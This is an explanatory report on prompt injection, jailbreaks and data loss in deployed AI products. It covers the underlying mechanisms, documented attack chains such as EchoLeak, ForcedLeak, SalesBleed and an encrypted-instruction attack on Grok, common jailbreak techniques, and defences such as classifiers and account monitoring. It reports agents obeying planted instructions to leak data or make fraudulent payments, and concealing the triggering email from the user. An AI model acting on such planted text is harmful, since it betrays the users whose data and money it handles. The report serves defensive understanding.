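# Security controls against prompt injection, jailbreaks and data loss in deployed AI systems, and the role of security teams in AI governance

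## What are prompt injection, jailbreaks and data loss, and why are language models open to them?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies build these models into products that answer customers, search internal files, browse the web and deal with email. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. Data loss means that confidential information reaches someone not entitled to it, by attack or by accident. The three often occur together, since an attacker who can inject instructions usually wants data. But they have different victims and partly different causes, and a control that works against one may not work against another.

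### The parts of a deployed product

In an assistant that reads a worker's email and can send replies, for example, the model only takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around the model decides what goes in and acts on what comes out.

The company running the assistant (its operator) writes a system prompt, which holds standing instructions such as "draft replies in the worker's tone" and "never commit to a payment". The worker types a user message, perhaps asking for an answer to a supplier's question about the March invoice. The software then searches the mailbox and fetches the supplier's email and a few older ones, a step called retrieval. It may add notes from earlier sessions, which make up the assistant's memory. The assistant also has tools, which are functions such as "search mailbox" or "send message" that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format.

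An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, and that chooses and carries out actions over several steps. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes an agent as a loop in which software prompts the model, processes the output, runs whatever function the output selects, and puts the results into the next prompt. Before each turn, the software joins everything into one long text called the context. In the invoice example, the operator wrote one part of the context, the worker wrote another, and the supplier wrote a third. The supplier's part is untrusted content because an outsider could have put anything there.

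A model on its own, without access to a worker's mailbox, can do little more than produce a bad answer. Deployment gives it real data that it can leak and permission to act in the worker's name. It also exposes the model to text from strangers, since anyone who knows the worker's address can add text to the model's context by sending an email. Six security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) that every added component gives attackers another way in. For instance, a web search tool can bring injected instructions into the context from any page it returns.

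### Who attacks and who suffers

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model write something its developer or operator has ruled out. The harm falls on the operator and on whoever is on the receiving end of the output. NIST describes two gaps in safety training that jailbreaks exploit, and an attacker can exploit either without a mailbox, a tool or a third party. First, developers train a model both to follow users' instructions and to refuse harmful ones, so an attacker can look for requests that bring these aims into conflict. Second, safety training doesn't cover everything the model understands, so an attacker can get around it by, for example, translating the request into a less common language.

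Prompt injection can also come from the user, who might type something that overrides the operator's system prompt or gets the model to reveal it. This is direct injection. In indirect injection, which matters more for the email assistant, the instructions sit in content that the model reads. Suppose an outsider sends the worker a message with a line of invisible text telling any AI system to forward recent contracts to an outside address. The next morning the worker asks for a summary of new mail, and the assistant forwards the contracts. The worker has done nothing wrong and may not notice. NIST describes a nearly identical case and notes that many indirect injections mainly harm the primary user. The planted text might instead falsify the summary or stop the assistant from working. NIST also describes an email that could act as a worm by getting the assistant to send similar messages to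 everyone in the contact list.

Data loss can happen without an attacker. NIST's definition of *data loss* covers exposure through both theft and leakage. If the assistant can search files that the worker was never meant to open, an innocent question about next year's plans could return a list of planned redundancies. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, treats accidental loss as the typical kind for language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's account, users enter personal data, financial data or passwords by mistake, and the material later appears in other interactions.

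Usage of these terms varies. Pillar Security, in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, notes that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. There is some logic to this, as both work through crafted input. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", argues that the two are different (Willison, 2024). By his definitions, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text. The distinction matters to anyone buying a product that promises "prompt injection protection", because it may cover one of the two, or only part of one.

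### Why a sentence in an email can work as an order

Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", according to Wikipedia. That September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the passage to be translated contained an instruction to do something else, even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases.

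Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website looks up a customer by pasting the name a visitor types straight into an SQL command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a command of their own can end the name early and make the database run that command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder for the name and supplying the visitor's text separately. The database engine enforces the separation by treating the text only as a value, so nobody has to recognise an attack.

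Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a model that accepted the two separately, but injections in the data field still worked on it. By April 2023 Willison thought such a separation would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the architecture of the time.

The difficulty is that the model has no separate components for executing instructions and looking things up in data. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The operator's system prompt influences the output because training has made some continuations likely after text of that sort, and a sentence in the supplier's email influences the output in the same way.

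Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the context in tags that give its role (system, user, tool result) and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how they fail. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the trace that a tag leaves. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average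 was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so the result depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags.

Attacks also tend to succeed more often when a model confuses roles. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% when probes showed the least role confusion to 70% when they showed the most. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment points to a cause. When the researchers rephrased planted text to keep its argument but remove its imitation of the model's reasoning style, attack success fell from 61% to 10%. That experiment tested only one special kind of attack, and newer models may weigh tags differently.

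One possible fix is to add the missing label inside the model. In a standard model each token has a single embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, so the word "send" enters the computation in the same form whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed angle, which made data distinguishable from instructions starting at the first layer. They then fine-tuned several small models in the ordinary way, without showing them any attacks. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The missing label therefore seems to be part of the cause, but it can hardly be all of it, because models with a reliable label on every token still acted on more than a quarter of the attacks in the second benchmark.

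Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the problem into a theorem. Suppose an observer has to guess from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text was trusted or untrusted, and both are equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate any observer can reach is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they do not overlap. Words like "you" and "should" occur in system prompts and in emails alike, with one embedding each. The sets therefore overlap, TV is below 1, and some error is unavoidable. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same calculation that settles refusals and tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover the endless ways of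 encoding one message. They conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention.

The overlap is a fact about raw embeddings, but Pant and colleagues assume it, rather than derive it, deeper in the network, where each representation has absorbed the text around it. Their proof that the failure rate is above zero also doesn't establish whether it is one in ten or one in a billion. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), which reaches a similar result for defences wrapped around a model, has a comparable gap. It lists among its limitations that the guaranteed failures may sit exactly at the threshold of unsafe behaviour, where they could be harmless. For a defender, the more useful part of the Pant theorem is probably its list of exemptions, which includes systems where a mechanism outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

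### The inherently confusable deputy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar position in December 2025 without the mathematics. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. Parameterised queries work because a database already processes instructions and data differently, whereas in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the operator's instructions and tags that mark out data all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

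David C proposes a different comparison, with the confused deputy, a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on the user's behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler could also write to the company's billing file, which users could not. University lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

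A programmer can fix that fault by making the compiler use the user's authority, rather than its own, whenever it opens a file that the user named. The email assistant similarly holds the worker's permissions while it processes a stranger's words. But the fix depends on identifying who made each request, which the model cannot do reliably. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

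On this view, planning starts from the damage an attacker could do. David C reasons that if an attacker can steer the assistant, the worst outcome is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to its tools. This makes the old security rule of least privilege more important. Under that rule, a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The six agencies' guidance cites an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of permissions drawn too broadly. Even with all chosen controls in place, some risk will remain, which is called residual risk. David C warns organisations to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

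The argument concerns current models, and "may never" is weaker than "cannot". Still, no general solution had appeared by the summer of 2026. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June. In August OWASP's practitioners ranked it first among the risks of language model applications for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found easier ways in. David C's history of SQL injection suggests that a low count could still rise. The attack was first described in the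 1990s but peaked only around 2010, when SQL was central to many websites and few of them had dealt with the problem.

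## How do injected instructions reach a deployed product, and what harm have they done?

An injected instruction can arrive in any text that an outsider can write and the product later reads. The inbox is the obvious entry point for an email assistant, but most business products have several entry points.

| Route | Who can write there | Why the product reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone with a website, and often anyone who can comment on one | To answer a question, summarise a page or carry out a task online |
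| Email, calendar invitations, shared documents | Anyone who knows an address or can share a file | To search, summarise or reply |
| Public forms and comment fields | Any visitor, usually without logging in | To process sales enquiries, support requests or feedback |
| Code repositories | On a public project, anyone with an account | To sort bug reports, review changes or write code |
| Tool descriptions and tool results | Whoever runs the outside service | To learn what a tool does and what it returned |
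| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the assistant saved earlier | To carry facts and preferences into new sessions |
| Messages from other agents | Anyone who has already influenced the other agent | To divide up a larger task |

The person harmed often never sees the planted text. For example, a visitor might type instructions into a company's enquiry form, and the text stays in a database until an employee asks an assistant to review the week's enquiries. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack may not need any input from the user.

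Tool descriptions are a less familiar route. A tool from another company comes with a short text explaining what it does and how to call it, and the software puts that text in the model's context so the model can choose between tools. Whoever maintains the tool can write to the model directly, and may be able to change the text after the operator has approved the tool. A legitimate tool can also bring in instructions written by someone else. In 2025 the security firm Zenity used manipulated tickets in Jira, a task tracker, to extract API keys (passwords that programs use) through the coding assistant Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Cursor read the tickets through a connection to Jira.

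If an assistant saves an injected instruction to its memory, the instruction may remain after the user deletes the email it came in. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that the security company Varonis disclosed in August 2026. CoSnitch combined malicious links with lasting changes to Copilot's memory. Microsoft has patched the flaws.

When agents pass work to each other, an attacker needs to reach only one of them directly. Shared files can have a similar effect, since a document edited by one assistant may become another's input. In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), published after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft, Håkon Måløy described injections that spread through Word files.

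### Source and sink

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) borrows source-sink analysis from security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI's examples of sinks are sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool. Reading hostile text therefore doesn't by itself send anything to an attacker. In the email assistant, the supplier's message is a source and the "send message" tool is a sink.

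An operator can use this analysis to reduce the risk by limiting either what an assistant reads or what it can do. If an assistant reads strangers' email but can only show plain text to its user, it might still give a false summary, but it can't forward the contracts. Strangers also can't inject instructions into an assistant that reads only what its own user types, even if it can send messages.

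Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is closely related, but it counts access to private data as a separate ingredient. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, says that theft becomes possible whenever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. This seems the better checklist for theft, since an agent without access to confidential data has little to leak. OpenAI's version also covers other harms, such as an unwanted payment or a deleted file.

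### From crude commands to plausible requests

Early injections could be as simple as a line in a Wikipedia article addressed to any AI system that visited the page. OpenAI reports that newer models are less vulnerable to such plain commands, and that the most effective real-world attacks now resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people.

Its example is a 2025 email that outside researchers reported. The email follows up on "restructuring materials" from a meeting the previous Thursday and lists some routine tasks. It then states that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing, but the user's request in that test suited the attacker. The user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that could supply information about the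 new employee process.

Such an email contains no phrase that is suspicious in itself, so detecting the attack would require knowing whether the meeting took place and whether the compliance system exists. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this sort. It recommends treating the agent like a customer service worker whose employer limits how much they can refund because some customers will deceive them.

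OpenAI bases its claim about the trend on its own experience, and outside evidence is mixed. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, classified 85.2% of the persuasion and evasion methods in its web detections as social engineering. But that category includes claims to be in "god mode" or "developer mode", which are not subtle. Unit 42 also counted attempts, whereas OpenAI described the attacks that work best.

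### EchoLeak, from an email to an outgoing request

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a worker's email and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential data by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past each of Microsoft's defences.

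The injected instructions came in the email, which passed Microsoft's classifier for such instructions because it read like an ordinary request to its human recipient. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal material, which put the attacker's words and the confidential data in the same context.

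Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the attack needed another way to get data out. The planted text made Copilot include an image in its answer, with confidential details in the image's web address. Microsoft's software removed external links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. When the answer appeared on screen, the employee's software automatically tried to load the image, and that request sent the details to an outside server.

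The remaining defence was a browser policy that allowed images only from approved domains. The attack got around it by using a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch an outside address on request. The planted text also told Copilot not to mention the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen what looked just like a broken link or image.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click anything, though they do have to use Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before it became public on June 11, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not reached sensitive user data.

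EchoLeak showed that several defences in a row can all fail when each one has a gap, and that a feature as ordinary as loading a picture can send data out. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of a prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system, which seems too strong for a flaw that only researchers are known to have used. The basic pattern wasn't new either, as Willison had already seen it in a dozen products.

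Researchers found more flaws in Copilot after the fix. In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which needed one click on a link and which Microsoft has patched (eSecurity Planet, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, describes three new zero-click attack chains in the same product, which again began with emails and ended in data theft.

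### Demonstrations against other products

Researchers also found and demonstrated the flaws in this group. The most instructive are probably the repeated ones in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for agents that work with customer records. Many Salesforce customers put a "Web-to-Lead" form on their websites, where anyone can submit a sales enquiry. In 2025 the company Noma Security planted instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, the agent followed the hidden instructions as well as the employee's (The Hacker News, 2025). It could then send customer data to a web domain that Salesforce still trusted, even though the domain's registration had expired and anyone could buy it for about $5.

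Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak, and it received a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by September 8, 2025, Salesforce had regained control of the domain and restricted Agentforce to a list of trusted addresses.

These measures dealt with the sink but left the form open as a source, and other researchers exploited it twice more. Capsule Security showed that text in a public lead form could make an Agentforce agent return customer data by email. Zenity then disclosed SalesBleed in September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SalesBleed got around the trusted-address control by using DNS, the system that looks up where a web address leads, because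 the lookup itself can carry data out. Zenity's demonstration took company names and deal sizes, but an attacker could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce completed the fix on August 18.

Capsule also found a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that text in a SharePoint form could trigger an agent's connected actions and send customer data to an attacker's email address. The flaw, CVE-2026-21520, has a severity score of 7.5. Microsoft issued a fix, and STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) reports no known exploitation. MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection,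 an old category for software that fails to neutralise special characters in a command. The category is an awkward fit because a language model has no fixed set of special characters to neutralise.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke AI agents within roughly ten days in July 2026, with targets ranging from a browser assistant to stored memory. Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could take over Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The assistant waited for a click before starting one of its nine built-in tasks but never checked whether a person had clicked. Manifold rated the flaw high, and critical for users who had switched on a mode called "Act without asking". The weakness was in the ordinary software around the model, which passed on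 a forged request as though it came from the user, so the attack did not need planted text to fool the model.

Noma's GitLost, also from July, is a plainer case of injection. GitHub, the code-hosting service, offers agents that can respond automatically to issues, which are public bug reports. Cross (2026), in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, reports that a crafted issue in an organisation's public repository could make the agent reveal the contents of its private ones. The agent refused at first, but adding a single linking word changed its response. The larger mistake was probably giving the agent standing permission to read every repository in the organisation, since handling a public bug report seldom requires access to private code.

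In August 2026 Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa disclosed an attack on the chatbot Grok that exposed users' chats and other personal information. The attack began when a user asked Grok to summarise a web page containing encrypted instructions and the key to them. Filters that scan incoming text would detect only meaningless characters, but Grok could decrypt the instructions and follow them. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), Adversa had reported the flaw in June, and Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared. Injected instructions can therefore still work without looking like plausible requests.

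### What people have planted on the open web

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but little about how often criminals try it. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

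Some of the real injections were pranks by website owners, such as telling visiting assistants to change their tone. Others were meant to make AI systems recommend a business, summarise a page in a particular way or go away. One site's injection was designed to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and at least one of those looked like an experiment. A few sites contained instructions for agents to delete the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

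Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many. Google searched Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It searched for known phrases, so it could have missed attacks that avoid them. The search would also not cover the persuasive emails that OpenAI describes.

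Unit 42 had published a more alarming account in March. It documented 12 cases, identified 22 techniques and concluded that attackers were actively using web-based injection. One scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. But the most common aim, at 28.6% of detections, was to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan, followed by data destruction at 14.2%.

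Unit 42 rated severity by the attacker's intent because defenders have limited visibility into which attacks succeed. An instruction to delete an agent's database therefore counts as critical even if no agent has obeyed it. Unit 42 also knew of no confirmed successful attack on an ad-checking system in use.

Forcepoint, another security company, described ten live injections in April whose aims included financial fraud, data destruction and API key theft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

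Two campaigns that the security company Zscaler reported in July look more like organised crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler sent a test agent to the sites with 26 different models, and four of them made the fraudulent payment in a sandbox. Two models judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but none did when they could compare it with the real one.

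Companies also use these methods to promote their products. Microsoft found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that were meant to bias the recommendations of AI assistants. This may be one of the more widespread uses of injection, but it is hard to measure because a slightly biased recommendation looks much like an honest one.

In a December 2026 case, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent found that ordinary queries were returning errors with instructions for the agent to provide the computer's login name, its public IP address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company described this as a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning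 such information as prompts.

The developer supplied nothing, and no evidence has emerged that any other agent did. Some details remain unclear, but Alibaba Cloud confirmed the basic facts. It blamed a high rate of requests, though the developer could get the same response with a single request and another forum user couldn't reproduce it at all. The text came over a properly authenticated connection from a supplier the developer had chosen. The case is therefore a useful warning that a valid certificate establishes who sent a message but doesn't establish that an agent should follow its instructions.

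### Confirmed criminal damage

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money or data to criminals through an injection. Researchers found the named product flaws, and the web surveys count planted instructions but cannot show whether any agent followed them. On this evidence, confirmed criminal damage is much smaller than the damage the demonstrations show is possible.

The true figure is probably higher than the confirmed one. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak would see a broken image and have little reason to report anything. Small losses may also never be recorded. If an agent paid for the fake licence key that Zscaler found, its owner would lose $3 and might mistake the charge for a normal software expense. Criminals also seem to be getting more interested in these attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported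 in August that they were developing injection tools to use against agents. Google expects attacks to increase in scale and sophistication because agents are now more valuable targets and automation has made attacks cheaper.

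## How do product makers stop jailbreaks, and how well does it work?

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, so a product maker can't keep the attack out by limiting whose text the model reads. Developers first trained the model to refuse. Refusal training alone kept failing, and they have since added several other defences around the model.

### Refusal training

After general training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous. In refusal training, developers give the model many harmful requests and adjust it until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. The same network produces refusals and all other responses, and no separate rule checks the request first.

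The classic account of why safety training fails to stop jailbreaks is *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. It introduced the usual names for the two gaps that NIST also describes. "Competing objectives" refers to the conflict between helping and refusing, and "mismatched generalization" refers to the inputs that safety training misses. Wei and colleagues built attacks from these two ideas and tested them on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, using unsafe requests from the developers' own red teaming. For every request, at least one attack worked. They concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because a more capable model also understands more kinds of input that its safety training missed.

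Later evidence fits this. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

Most types of jailbreak use one or both of the two gaps. Some wrap the request in fiction or give the model a role to play. Others disguise it with an encoding or a rare language, or split it into several questions that each look harmless. "Many-shot" jailbreaks fill a long context with examples of an assistant complying. In automated methods, software searches for strings of characters that happen to work.

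Refusal training has improved a great deal since 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the product's other safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of jailbreak attempts in the most severe biology category and 91.5% of those in cybersecurity. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3% and 59.0%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so Astra can't simply have learned to recognise one attacker's habits.

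A new version of a model can also refuse fewer harmful requests than its predecessors. In October 2026 the independent evaluator SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers switched off. The model refused only 2.1% of one set of hazardous requests, all of which earlier models had refused, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with full production safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so the outer layers stopped requests that the model itself failed to refuse. OpenAI also adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

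### Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden. Detectors for prompt injection work similarly but look for injected instructions. The best-documented classifiers against jailbreaks are Anthropic's, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

Anthropic begins with a "constitution", which here means a plain-language description of which kinds of content to block and which to allow. A language model then writes large numbers of requests and answers that fit each category, and software reworks these examples into many forms. Anthropic also trains the classifiers on a large pool of harmless material so that they learn what not to block. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new training data without waiting to collect real attacks.

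The resulting system has two classifiers. One reads the model's answer as it streams out and can stop it partway through. The answer is a good place to check because an attacker can disguise a request in many ways but still needs an answer with usable information. An attacker can also ask for a disguised answer, so the other classifier reads the user's input and looks for attempts to get around the first.

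Anthropic reported that in automated tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs, a substantial increase for a company serving millions of users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that needs less compute and fixes a weakness in the original. The earlier output classifier checked only the model's answer, so a dangerous answer could look harmless if the user had agreed on a code word with the model earlier in the conversation. The new "exchange classifier" checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

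Running such a classifier on everything would be expensive, so a lightweight one screens all traffic and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. The average cost per exchange is then

c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and f the share of exchanges that go on to the second stage. To take an invented example, if the cheap check costs a hundredth as much as the expensive one and escalates 2% of traffic, the average falls to 3% of c₂. The price of this design is that an attack which gets past the cheap check never meets the expensive one, so the first stage has to err towards suspicion.

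Some of the checks also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harmful content. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Perez and Sharma combined probes with external classifiers, which made the system more robust and reduced the computation it needed.

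The complete system used one-fortieth as much computation as the baseline exchange classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. In over 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. This tests for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attack that got full answers to seven of the eight questions would still count as a success for the defence.

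OpenAI's system works similarly. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a model trained to reason about safety policy then decides whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers that can pause an answer partway through while a separate check decides whether to block the rest. These classifiers need retraining for each new model because activation patterns differ between models.

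### Accounts, identity checks and bounties

An attacker can keep trying to get past even a very good classifier. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 63% after 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why suppliers monitor accounts as well as single conversations.

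When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, make its refusals stricter, restrict what it can do, or suspend it. This also helps against users who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. It works less well if they spread the pieces over several accounts, a threat OpenAI plans for.

Identity checks are meant for cases where the text of a request doesn't show whether the user intends harm. A criminal and someone paid to test software can send identical requests for code that exploits a flaw. OpenAI's Daybreak programme lets verified security workers do more than other users. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was asked to write code demonstrating software flaws. It completed 2.4% of the tasks under the default safeguards and 92% with an access level called Daybreak Blue, so the default safeguards block nearly all of this work, including legitimate work. Verified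 accounts are attractive to thieves, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model to different groups of users under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is the version for general release, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

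Suppliers also run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers to report weaknesses privately. In mid-2026 Anthropic opened one for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for such reports. A jailbreak is harder to fix than an ordinary software bug, which a programmer can often fix by correcting the faulty line of code. A classifier has to be trained to recognise the reported technique, and it may then flag legitimate requests too.

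### How much legitimate work to block

Every classifier has a threshold, and a stricter one catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it stops about 100 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its blocking threshold for cybersecurity so that it catches some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the threshold then tends to reach this band rather than the dangerous requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that users would find this frustrating.

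Anthropic later published the four categories its classifiers try to distinguish. The classifiers aim to block everything in the "prohibited" category, such as ransomware, and everything in "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). They block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Ordinary work such as debugging should get through, though some of it falls inside the margin and gets blocked.

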